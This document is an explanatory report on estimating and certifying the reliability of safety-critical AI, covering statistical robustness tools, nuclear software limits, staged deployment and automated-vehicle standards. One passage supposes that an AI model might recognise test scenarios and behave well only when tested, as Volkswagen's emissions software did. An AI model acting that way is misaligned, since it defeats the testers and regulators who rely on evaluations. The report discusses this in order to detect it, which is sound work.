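
Conservative Bayesian inference can also give extreme answers. If the assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into only two ranges, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many successes there are. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that it shows the assessor's beliefs were too weak to support the claim. They also accept that the stated beliefs would strongly influence the result when requirements are extremely strict. The method is therefore most useful for modest thresholds, where it stops an assessor from relying on unjustified beliefs.

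### A public threshold and a statistical tool

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certificate for high-risk AI. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs that the system must handle, such as camera images with a certain amount of glare. The developer then tests the system with statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA, which don't need access to the network's internal workings. Because the authority publishes both the probability and the range, anyone who can run the system can repeat the test and challenge the certificate.

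This separation is the best part of the proposal. It takes the choice of an acceptable risk away from the company that would profit from a lenient threshold, and it would supply the figures that Article 9 of the EU AI Act leaves out.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, developed the first of the two tools for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Take an image and make about 1,000 random variations of it, none of which differs from the original by more than a set amount.
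2. Run the network on each variation and record the highest confidence score that it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again. If that doesn't work either, stop without a result.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the chance that a wrong label's score exceeds a cutoff, such as 60%.

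In one example, the scores averaged about 50% with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The cutoff was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 4% of them exceed a cutoff at that level.

Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images produced bell-shaped scores before the transformation. With it, the tool gave a result in 82% of runs in one experiment and 90% in another. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended the method to whole categories by averaging the results for many images and calculating a margin of error.

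The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared it with an exact method on six small networks. The exact method divides up the whole range of inputs and measures the share that leads to a violation. RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact results for all six networks, but for four of them RoMA made the network look slightly safer than it was. For networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours, so there were no exact results to check RoMA's estimates against.

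The six networks had true violation rates between 10.6% and 95%. An error of one percentage point is small at those rates, but it is ten million times a limit of one in a billion. The comparison supports using RoMA to measure common failures but provides no evidence about rare ones.

RoMA also leaves out some important failures. It measures whether small changes disturb a correct answer, and gRoMA skips any image that the network already gets wrong. The network in the gRoMA study misclassified 6.3% of its ordinary test images, yet every category had a robustness score above 99.5%. In a braking system, a pedestrian whom the network missed in the original image would not affect the score.

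RoMA also doesn't count wrong answers as failures when their confidence is below the cutoff. Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low, but in an emergency there may be no time for a warning. Levy and Perl use the same symbol, δ, for this cutoff and for the acceptable failure probability, so an authority that adopted the scheme would have to distinguish the two.

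### Testing a brake to one failure in a billion hours

Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with a vision system for automatic emergency braking. They borrow aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often the car would encounter it. The developer then runs gRoMA on images of pedestrians and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If that bound is no higher than 10⁻⁹, the system receives its certificate.

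Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample average is too low by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²)

Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use the inequality to work out the sample size in advance, but they don't give a figure. With t at 10⁻⁹ and the chance at 1%, n is 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The number is so large because the inequality doesn't account for how rare failures are, though even the failure-free rule, which does, requires 4.6 billion hours.

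The gRoMA study used a much wider margin of error, five percentage points, with 100 images per category. Even that margin depended on the bell curve, which let the researchers assume that scores for different images would stay within a narrow range. If the scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would allow up to a 61% chance that the average was off by more than the margin in one direction.

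The units don't match either, because gRoMA estimates a probability of error per altered image and the limit is per hour. At 30 images a second, 10⁻⁹ per image would mean about one failure in 10,000 hours if every error counted as a failure.

RoMA can produce a figure as low as 10⁻⁹ from 1,000 samples only by calculating it from the bell curve. A value with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded lies six standard deviations above the average, but the highest of 1,000 samples is usually only a little more than three above it. The figure therefore relies on an assumption about the curve's shape beyond the highest sample.

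A small error in that assumption can greatly change the estimated probability. If the scores follow a curve with slightly thicker tails (Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), the probability beyond six standard deviations is about 4 in 10 million, or 400 times the limit. A check on 1,000 samples would usually miss the difference.

Levy and Perl call the braking example a "structured proof-of-concept" and report no measured failure rate for a real brake. They warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and they want a full trial on a deployed system. The evidence supports these cautions better than it supports their promise of a "definitive, auditable upper bound".

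The two-stage structure doesn't depend on RoMA. If an authority set a limit of one missed pedestrian per 10,000 images from real driving, a developer could test 30,000 such images and count the misses, without assuming any curve. RoMA could still help find weak spots. In the original study, small changes were more than four times as likely to cause a wrong answer for cats as for trucks, which would be a good reason to collect more pictures of cats.

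### How a test can mislead

The calculations so far assume that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, that the tester notices every failure, and that the system in service is the one that was tested. A larger sample doesn't correct a mistake in any of these assumptions.

A wrong operational profile can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose a referral system makes one dangerous error per 100,000 adults and one per 1,000 children. If children make up 2% of the test cases, it will make about 3 dangerous errors per 100,000 cases. In a hospital where 30% of patients are children, it will make about 31 per 100,000 patients.

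Littlewood notes that engineers tested the Sizewell B software intensively before the plant received its licence, but the test cases were not representative of real demands, so assessors could not base a direct reliability claim on them. In the gRoMA study, the airplane category got the highest score. The researchers had expected a high score because the airplane images all showed one type of airliner that was also in the training data. A tester can detect an unrepresentative mix of test cases by comparing it with records of real use and by reporting the failure rate for each group of cases separately.

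Correlated trials make a sample look larger than it is. According to Salako and Zhao, causes of correlation include inputs that trigger a fault arriving close together, as when a vehicle drives into bad weather, and one failure corrupting a program's memory and leading to more. If 30,000 images come from 300 drives, and all the images from a drive succeed or fail together, the test has only 300 independent trials. If the test finds no failures, it rules out failure rates above about 1 in 100, while 30,000 independent trials would rule out rates above about 1 in 10,000.

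Correlation appears as clusters of failures, or as a higher chance of failure immediately after another failure. A record with no failures can't show whether there is correlation, so the assessor has to look at how the tester collected the cases. Salako and Zhao find situations where a few failures would justify more confidence than none. One plausible reason is that scattered failures are evidence of independence.

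Testers also miss failures. If they catch only one in five, 30,000 apparently clean trials rule out only failure rates above 1 in 2,000. Missed failures are a particular risk when one AI model judges another's answers, because the judge may accept the same mistakes. They don't show up in the results, so the tester has to plant known failures among the outputs and count how many the judge finds.

A change to the software after the test also makes the result out of date, unless, as Thomas notes, someone can show formally that the change can't affect reliability. A company may change the instructions, filters or data around an AI model while keeping the model's name. A record of the exact configuration makes such changes visible. If the company doesn't disclose the configuration, the tester can regularly rerun a fixed set of inputs and look for a shift in the answers.

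Some systems may behave differently when someone is testing them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI model could similarly recognise a test from an artificial scenario or an unusually tidy prompt, whether or not anyone intended it to. More trials of the same kind would then show only the good behaviour, but the model would fail more often in real use than on test cases of similar content and difficulty. A tester can look for this difference earlier by disguising test cases as ordinary requests and checking whether the failure rate changes.

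Small changes to a prompt's wording or formatting can change the test result. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) gave 11 openly available language models 160 harmful requests and scored how reliably each model refused. Each request came in 20 versions that differed only in details such as the wording around the request, punctuation and capital letters. For most models, the gap between the best and worst versions was at least 5 percentage points, equivalent to a different outcome on 8 of the 160 requests. For one model, Mixtral 8x7B, the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 32 requests.

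Levy and Perl cite this study as evidence about "leading" models, but it covered fairly small ones, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models may be more or less sensitive. Layout belongs in the operational profile, because a tester who uses a single template for every request won't see how the refusal rate changes with layout. The simplest remedy is to choose each trial's layout at random from those that real users produce, and to report results for the worst layout separately if attackers could exploit it.

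Stanovsky and colleagues conclude more broadly that regulators should not approve AI systems on the basis of benchmarks at all. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand slower ones, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how a language model will respond to a request outside the test. This objection is strong against fixed sets of questions but weaker against a random sample of real requests, because the failure-free rule doesn't depend on knowing why a system fails. However, the result applies only to the uses that were sampled, so it stops applying when people start to use the system differently.

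## Allowing use when the tests fall short

Given the hazard, the hospitals' referral system should make at most one dangerous error per million referrals. As is usual, the tests can't show this. They rule out only rates above 1 in 10,000. Most ways of dealing with such a gap leave the system unchanged. Its owners can rely on it for less, add independent protection, restrict where it is used, or expand its use only as its operating record grows. If none of these is enough, they can refuse to use it.

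### Asking less of the component

The reliability required of a component usually follows from a requirement on the whole plant, so the plant's designers can change it, and British nuclear regulators made them do so. Under 1991 draft guidance from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, designers could claim no better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, whatever the tests showed. They therefore had to plan the plant around that figure before anyone wrote the software.

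Suppose a dangerous condition arises once in ten years and the owner can accept one accident in a million years. The protection may fail at most once in 100,000 demands, which is ten times better than the guidance allows designers to assume for software. The designers can either add a second safeguard that fails no more than one time in ten, or change the process so that the condition arises only once a century and the software alone is enough.

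*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, extended this advice. It called the levels of software reliability that anyone can demonstrate "quite modest" and recommended that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, should never depend on more than that. The advice doesn't make the plant less safe, provided that something else supplies the missing protection, but otherwise it is only a weaker standard.

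### Sizewell B

The protection system at Sizewell B was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands. Nobody could show that software was anywhere near that reliable, so the designers used two systems. A minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, describes a computer-based primary system that would protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system for the "less unlikely" ones.

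This division makes sense because rare faults need less protection. Suppose a fault occurs once a year and the protection against it fails once in 10 million demands. That fault would lead to an accident once in 10 million years. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years would lead to an accident equally rarely if the primary system alone responded and failed once in 1,000 demands.

Each system had four channels and acted when two of them signalled for action. This protects well against broken parts but not against a design mistake that all four channels share. In *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, Daly and Orme (1992) report that the reliability claimed for the two systems was limited by common-mode failures, which disable several channels at once, rather than by random breakdowns.

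According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the primary system's software without an acceptable safety case. That system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but, as described earlier, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000. The plant could tolerate the higher failure rate. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives the final figures as 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary, which multiply to 1 in 10 million. The justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

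Littlewood and colleagues, probably referring to Sizewell B, described recent British experience as very costly for each safety function, given the "rather modest integrity" that regulators had accepted.

### What British guidance says now

The limit of 1 in 10,000 still applies to any single computer-based safety system, although ONR would consider a stronger claim if software engineering improved. ONR plans to review the guidance in December 2026.

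Without a robust justification, an operator should not claim that a computer-based system fails less often than about 3 times in 10 demands. To claim higher reliability, the operator has to show that the supplier developed the system to a high standard, and a separate team has to examine the finished product. Both parts of the argument have to be sound. Statistical tests can support the argument, but the main evidence comes from analysing the design and how the supplier built the system.

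The permitted claim also depends on the system's safety class. A system in the middle class starts with a claim of 1 failure in 100 demands, and strong evidence can improve this to 1 in 1,000 but no further. If several minor computer systems help in the same emergency, together they should count for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, so that an operator can't exceed the limits by adding up many small claims.

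Where a plant needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material, ONR expects a simple hardware backup. It may accept two different computer systems as a special case, but it calls their independence an open question "despite significant research".

Strict limits can distort a risk analysis if the other figures in it are best estimates. A review of 52 documents for ONR, together with workshops in 2022, found that analysts usually assume a software fault disables every channel using that software. This assumption can make software dominate the results and draw attention away from other dangers. Ashmore's implausibly good figure caused the opposite distortion. The review also found that no single method could estimate software reliability accurately enough. ONR lets analysts use best estimates in the plant's overall risk model but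 keeps the cautious figure for deciding whether the computer system is acceptable. Supporting 1 in 10,000 as a best estimate takes about 7,000 failure-free tests, compared with 46,000 for 99% confidence.

### Why protections cannot simply be multiplied

Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent. If 5% of each channel's failures also affect the other, both would fail about 5 times in 100,000 demands, or 50 times as often. The remaining 95% would add only about one joint failure per million demands. A third channel with the same weakness would leave the joint failure rate almost unchanged.

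Different programs can fail together partly because separate teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give a less obvious reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. Even if the programs fail independently on the hard inputs, both fail on 1 in 10,000 inputs overall, which is 100 times the rate expected if they failed independently across all inputs.

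*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) summarises a well-known experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If all 27 had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on about 170 of the inputs. The actual number was much greater, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

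Critics attacked the experiment's credibility, and Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990. Later experiments by other researchers supported their conclusion. However, the programs in the experiment were far less reliable than the software in an aircraft or a reactor, so someone could argue that much better programs would fail independently. Butler and Finelli answer that no feasible experiment could show this, since joint failures of such programs would be too rare to observe.

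In one example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If the pair really fails together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run both versions for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure. The tester might then conclude that the versions fail independently and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of 1,000.

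Littlewood and Strigini note that in experiments, adding a second version still improved reliability, though by much less than if the versions had failed independently. The experiments therefore support adding different protections, but not assuming that their combined failure rate is the product of their individual rates.

Rushby describes an arrangement that justifies a stronger reliability claim. A complex channel performs the task, and a much simpler monitor checks for dangerous behaviour. The assessor multiplies the complex channel's failure probability by the probability that the monitor has any fault, which gives an upper bound on the pair's failure probability. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor has a 1% chance of having a fault, the pair fails at most about once in 100,000 demands.

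That calculation assumes the assessor's doubts about the two channels are independent. A misunderstood hazard, for example, could undermine both, and Rushby suggests setting aside some probability for such causes. If the assessor sets aside 1 in 10,000, the total rises to about 1.1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possible shared mistake. A better monitor would then help much less than a better understanding of the hazard.

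The same problem arises when people check a machine's work. The hospitals needed clinicians to catch 99% of the referral system's dangerous errors. The clinicians might catch 99% of ordinary errors but only 80% of the errors the system makes, because the same unusual cases mislead both. One dangerous error could then get through in every 50,000 referrals. The hospitals should therefore test the clinicians by planting errors like those the system makes.

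### Narrowing the conditions of use

A restriction helps most when failures cluster in situations that someone can recognise. The referral system in the earlier example was 100 times more likely to make a dangerous error with a child than with an adult. In the hospital where 30% of patients are children, restricting it to adults would cut dangerous errors from about 31 per 100,000 patients to fewer than one.

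Someone or something has to enforce the restriction. If the check missed 1 child in 100, the hospital would have about one dangerous error per 100,000 patients, so even an imperfect check would remove most of the danger. But if nobody records patients' ages reliably, the restriction has no effect in practice. A restriction on something vague, such as "complex cases", is even harder to enforce.

Restricting the permitted use also reduces the amount of relevant test data. If 30% of the 30,000 test referrals concerned children, only 21,000 are evidence about adults, and those rule out rates above about 1 in 7,000. The hospital may have good reason to believe that use for adults alone is safer, but it has less direct evidence about that use than it had about use for adults and children together. It can get more by testing the system on more adult referrals.

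Designers can also restrict what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating the most critical functions from the rest so that assessors can concentrate on a small part, as does the 1998 study group. For instance, an AI model that proposes valve settings can be less reliable if a separate program rejects every setting outside a safe range. The range then becomes the critical requirement, and an engineer can examine it without understanding the model.

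### Releasing in stages

For an observer with no prior knowledge, the survival formula gives a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure a 99% chance of surviving the next 100 hours and a 91% chance of surviving the next 1,000. Stages of use can therefore get longer as the failure-free record grows, without increasing the risk per stage. After 100,000 hours without failure, the next stage could last 10,000 hours with the same 91% chance of survival.

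Staging limits how much the system is used between its first failure and the decision to stop, but it doesn't make the system less likely to fail. If a system has run for 10,000 hours without a failure, and each stage is a tenth as long as the record so far, about 24 stages would take the record to 100,000 hours. The chance of getting there without a failure is only 10%, the same as if the developer had released the system everywhere at once.

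Suppose the developer needs a week to learn of a failure and switch off every copy. In that week, ten copies run for a total of 1,680 hours, and 1,000 copies run for 168,000. If the system fails once in 10,000 hours, the ten copies will probably have no further failures during the delay, but the 1,000 copies will have about 17. The size of a stage should therefore depend on how quickly failures are discovered as well as on the system's record. Errors in medical referrals may take months to discover, so a hospital that expanded use every week would learn nothing from one stage before starting the next.

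*Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) gives a mathematical basis for cautiously expanding the use of systems such as automated vehicles, and finds the practice sound under certain conditions. An assessor who has some justified trust in the system can expand its use faster.

A similar calculation shows how much prior trust adds. Suppose an assessor thinks the system has an even chance of never failing, and assumes the least favourable failure rate if it can fail. Before the system has run, the assessor can claim only a 50% chance that it will survive the first stage. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the assessor can claim at least a 97% chance that it will survive the next 1,000. An assessor who started at 10% could claim only 90%, about the same as someone with no prior knowledge. Since nobody can credibly claim that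 a large neural network will never fail, its assessor should plan with figures like the 90%. In every case the system is least proven in the first stage, so people or other equipment should provide the most protection then.

An obvious objection is that early users bear the risk of producing evidence that benefits later users. After 100 hours without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge would put the chance of a failure in the next 100 hours at 50%. After 10,000 hours without a failure, that chance would be only 1%. Consent and compensation partly answer the objection if early users know how short the record is, but not for bystanders or for patients who have no other hospital. A developer can reduce the unfairness by starting where the system brings the most benefit and where trained staff can step in, but that makes the early record less representative of ordinary use.

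### When to stop

A company that has already expanded a release has strong reasons to explain away a failure. Before each stage, it should therefore decide which events will stop the release, who can order the stop, and what evidence would allow a restart.

An accident usually comes too late to serve as a warning, but operators can get an earlier one by tracking how often the backup has to act. In the pressure vessel example, the design assumed that the AI model would let the pressure rise dangerously no more than once in ten years on average. If the shutdown system has to act twice in the first year, either that assumption is wrong or something with a 0.5% chance has happened. The operator should then stop using the model to control the vessel, even if nobody has been hurt.

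Stopping after a single rise would be stricter. Within the first year, this rule would have about a 10% chance of interrupting a model that exactly met the assumption, and a 63% chance of interrupting one that was ten times worse. Waiting for two rises would reduce the chance of catching the worse model to 26%. If a false alarm means a few days of manual operation, the stricter rule is clearly better.

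Littlewood and Strigini give a version of the survival formula that counts failures. Under it, one failure in 10,000 hours cuts the chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours from 91% to 83%. An unchanged system would need about 10,500 further failure-free hours to get back to 91%. That figure is a useful minimum for a restart rule when nobody has found the cause of the failure.

### What an update does to the record

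Usually the developer finds a cause and changes the software. Littlewood and colleagues treat any software change, even one that only adjusts calibration data, as a design change with "potentially unlimited effect".

The old version's record supports the new version only to the extent that an assessor can show the change did no harm. If the assessor is 95% confident of this and assumes that a harmful change would cause immediate failure, the 91% chance of surviving 1,000 hours falls to 86%. That may be acceptable for a small correction that engineers can trace through the program. Such confidence is hard to justify for a retrained neural network, because a change intended for one kind of input can affect others.

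Frequent updates also limit the operating record a system can build. A hundred copies that run continuously and receive a new version every month accumulate about 73,000 hours per version. If each version's record starts from zero, even a month without failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 24,000 hours. A developer who needs a stronger record has to run more copies, update less often or keep the safety functions in a separate part that rarely changes.

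ONR applies a strict version of this rule. Operators have to retest all their software even for a new version of the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, unless they can show that the machine code is identical. If independent checks find many faults, operators have to correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence.

A known security weakness may need a repair within hours, while a full reassessment takes months, and ONR acknowledges that the two are hard to reconcile. It advises designers to make security depend on updates as little as possible. If an urgent update is unavoidable, the developer can return to an earlier stage of deployment, with fewer copies and closer supervision, and expand again as evidence about the new version's reliability accumulates.

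### Refusing

Staged release depends on being able to survive the first failure and learn from it. A 1% chance of failure in the next 100 hours may be tolerable if a failure means a delayed appointment, but it is far too high if a failure means hundreds of deaths. A rule for stopping use after the first failure would come too late to prevent those deaths. Refusal is then the right decision unless independent protection or a narrower use can prevent that outcome from the start.

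Refusing to allow a system is harder to defend where people die waiting, as in a hospital without enough specialists. Even there, the benefit can justify the risk only if the reliability shown in testing is high enough to rule out the system causing more deaths than it prevents.

Whoever refuses a system should state what would reverse the decision, as the inspectorate did when it withheld approval of the Sizewell B software until there was an acceptable safety case. For the referral system, that could be passing the longer test described earlier, or proof that the clinicians catch enough of its errors. The developer can then decide whether the system is worth the cost of the evidence.

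## Setting a threshold for automated vehicles

Governments have gone further in choosing a threshold for automated vehicles than for most other AI systems. In June 2026 the British government proposed a standard that self-driving vehicles would have to meet before using public roads. The consultation document, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), uses human drivers as the comparison and rules out zero harm as the standard. The department considers zero collisions an unrealistic expectation because it expects these vehicles to handle some situations differently from people, which may create new risks in mixed traffic.

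### Which human driver?

Human drivers are an obvious baseline because they do the same job on the same roads, and the police already record many of their crashes. But a driving examiner and someone driving home drunk are both human drivers, so a regulator has to decide which kind the vehicle must match. The Law Commissions, two public bodies that recommend legal reforms in England, Wales and Scotland, consulted on three possible standards:

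1. match a competent and careful human driver
2. match a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
3. be safer overall than the average human driver

The second standard is the strictest, because it rules out every crash for which a court would blame a human driver. The third is the easiest to meet, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the commissions recommended that ministers set the standard.

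The government of the time proposed the first standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Several critics wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 limits the choice of threshold. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The June 2026 draft statement sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows.

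The government's main reason for not setting a standard above careful and competent driving is that nobody has defined one or a way to measure it. When the department asked people to describe driving that was better than this, many of the behaviours they listed were ones they also associated with careful and competent driving. A higher British standard could also add to the requirements in new United Nations rules, which use the same comparison. The department expects this would delay the introduction of the vehicles and any reduction in deaths they might bring.

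The argument about delay is stronger than the one about measurement, because "careful and competent" has no agreed measure either. Participants in the Department for Transport's public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. The department also cites DG Cities research that found that requiring more than careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support. In the department's summary of 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence, several respondents say that the public expects far more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, as it does of trains and aircraft. The respondents included industry groups and safety campaigners, but no academic institutions or disability groups.

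### Judging behaviour instead of counting crashes

Some respondents suggested a numerical threshold, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government rejected this and instead wrote ten principles for how the vehicles should behave. Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, interact safely with vulnerable road users and drive themselves only in the conditions they were designed for.

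The main reason was a shortage of evidence. Britain has no self-driving vehicles in service at scale, and the department does not expect early trials to produce enough data for statistically significant conclusions. Human crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Above all, crash figures are available only after vehicles are in use, so they can't help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

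Examiners can test how an automated vehicle behaves before its release, and Britain already has experience of testing human drivers. Its driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

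However, the department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will, as a group, be as safe as careful drivers. This is like assuming that software developed by SIL 3 methods achieves the SIL 3 failure rate. A driving test is informative about a person partly because people who can handle a busy junction can usually also recognise a fallen cyclist, but an automated vehicle may handle the junction perfectly and fail to recognise the cyclist. The behavioural principles are therefore a reasonable requirement for authorisation, but meeting them doesn't establish a vehicle's crash rate.

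Two of the principles limit how a company can make the comparison. Data on human drivers must come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The vehicles must also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Suppose 70 of every 100 people killed on certain roads are in cars and 30 are pedestrians. Automated vehicles that halved deaths in cars but increased pedestrian deaths by a fifth would reduce the total from 100 to 71 and still violate the second principle.

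The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. No final standard has followed. The trade association techUK, whose members are technology companies, reports in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department still has to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement. It supports both the proposed level and the use of behaviours instead of numbers, but wants more guidance. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne describe a law firm's request for stronger wording, arguing that requiring vehicles to "be considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than requiring them to match a careful and competent driver.

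### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, countries meeting at the UN in Geneva adopted two versions of the same rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

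As a general concept, the rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also require it to be free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes what a manufacturer had to provide under the draft approved in January:

- A safety management system covers the organisation's work from development to use on the road, with regular internal and external audits.
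- A safety case covers the vehicle's operational design domain, including the roads and weather it is built for.
- Tests combine simulation, closed tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible.
- In-service monitoring detects safety problems after release, reports them to the authorities and feeds them back into the analysis of hazards.

Vehicles must also record safety-related data. Authorities can examine the evidence and may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

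The rules set few fixed pass or fail criteria. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group said that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. The performance requirements in the January draft are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this is close to the Law Commissions' strictest standard. No feasible test could confirm that a system meets it, so it can only work as a goal, and approval has to rest on the safety case.

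The standard of a "competent and careful" human driver is similarly open to interpretation. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply it. They could compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver, check it against a list of behaviours or combine methods, and the guidance would not rank these approaches. Two manufacturers could therefore both satisfy the rule with different levels of safety.

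Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected to this in comments on the draft. It called the human comparison insufficient without objective criteria for judging whether a vehicle meets it. It also warned that a safety case could become an unreviewed declaration by the manufacturer. That risk is greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, than in Europe, where an authority must approve each type before sale. Independent review would solve the problem of unreviewed declarations but only part of the problem of missing criteria, because a reviewer also needs to know what level of safety to look for.

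The two versions take effect differently. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will enter into force six months later, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* initially reported a wait of about one month, which doesn't fit the treaty procedure.) The June vote established the global regulation but does not change any country's law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and has to give a reason if it can't. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

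### How many miles show that a vehicle is safe?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated the test mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the failure-free rule, the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than this is

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

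without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. British roads have roughly half the American death rate per mile, so the same demonstration would take roughly twice as many miles there. If careful and competent drivers cause half as many deaths as average ones, the distance doubles again.

As with any failure-free test, a safe fleet could still fail. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing. Smaller improvements are even harder to demonstrate. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it was safer at all.

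A large improvement takes far less driving to demonstrate. A test of 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would be just as strict on a fleet no safer than human drivers, and a fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing.

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, could now cover that distance together. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the International Energy Agency counted 8,000 of them in China and the United States in 2025. At an assumed 50,000 miles a year each, they would cover 580 million miles in about a year and a half. But several companies run them on different software, so their miles can't be pooled as evidence about any one system.

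Injuries provide evidence sooner than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the American rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. A fleet with 80% fewer injuries than average would need only about 8 million miles for the same 87% chance of passing. A hundred taxis could drive that in less than two years. The test would take longer in Britain, which records fewer injuries per mile, but still years instead of decades.

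This weakens the British government's case against numerical limits. Its argument holds for deaths, and for any decision made before the vehicles are in use. But it doesn't rule out a limit on injuries once a few hundred vehicles are in service, and the Act already requires an annual report on their safety.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most detailed safety record. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's own peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without anyone behind the wheel, up to January 2025. The study compared the cars' crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities.

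| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes causing serious injury | 85% | 56.7 million miles |
| Crashes injuring pedestrians | 92% | 56.7 million miles |
| Crashes injuring cyclists | 82% | 56.7 million miles |
| Crashes injuring motorcyclists | 82% | 56.7 million miles |
| Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% | 25.3 million miles |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 88% | 25.3 million miles |

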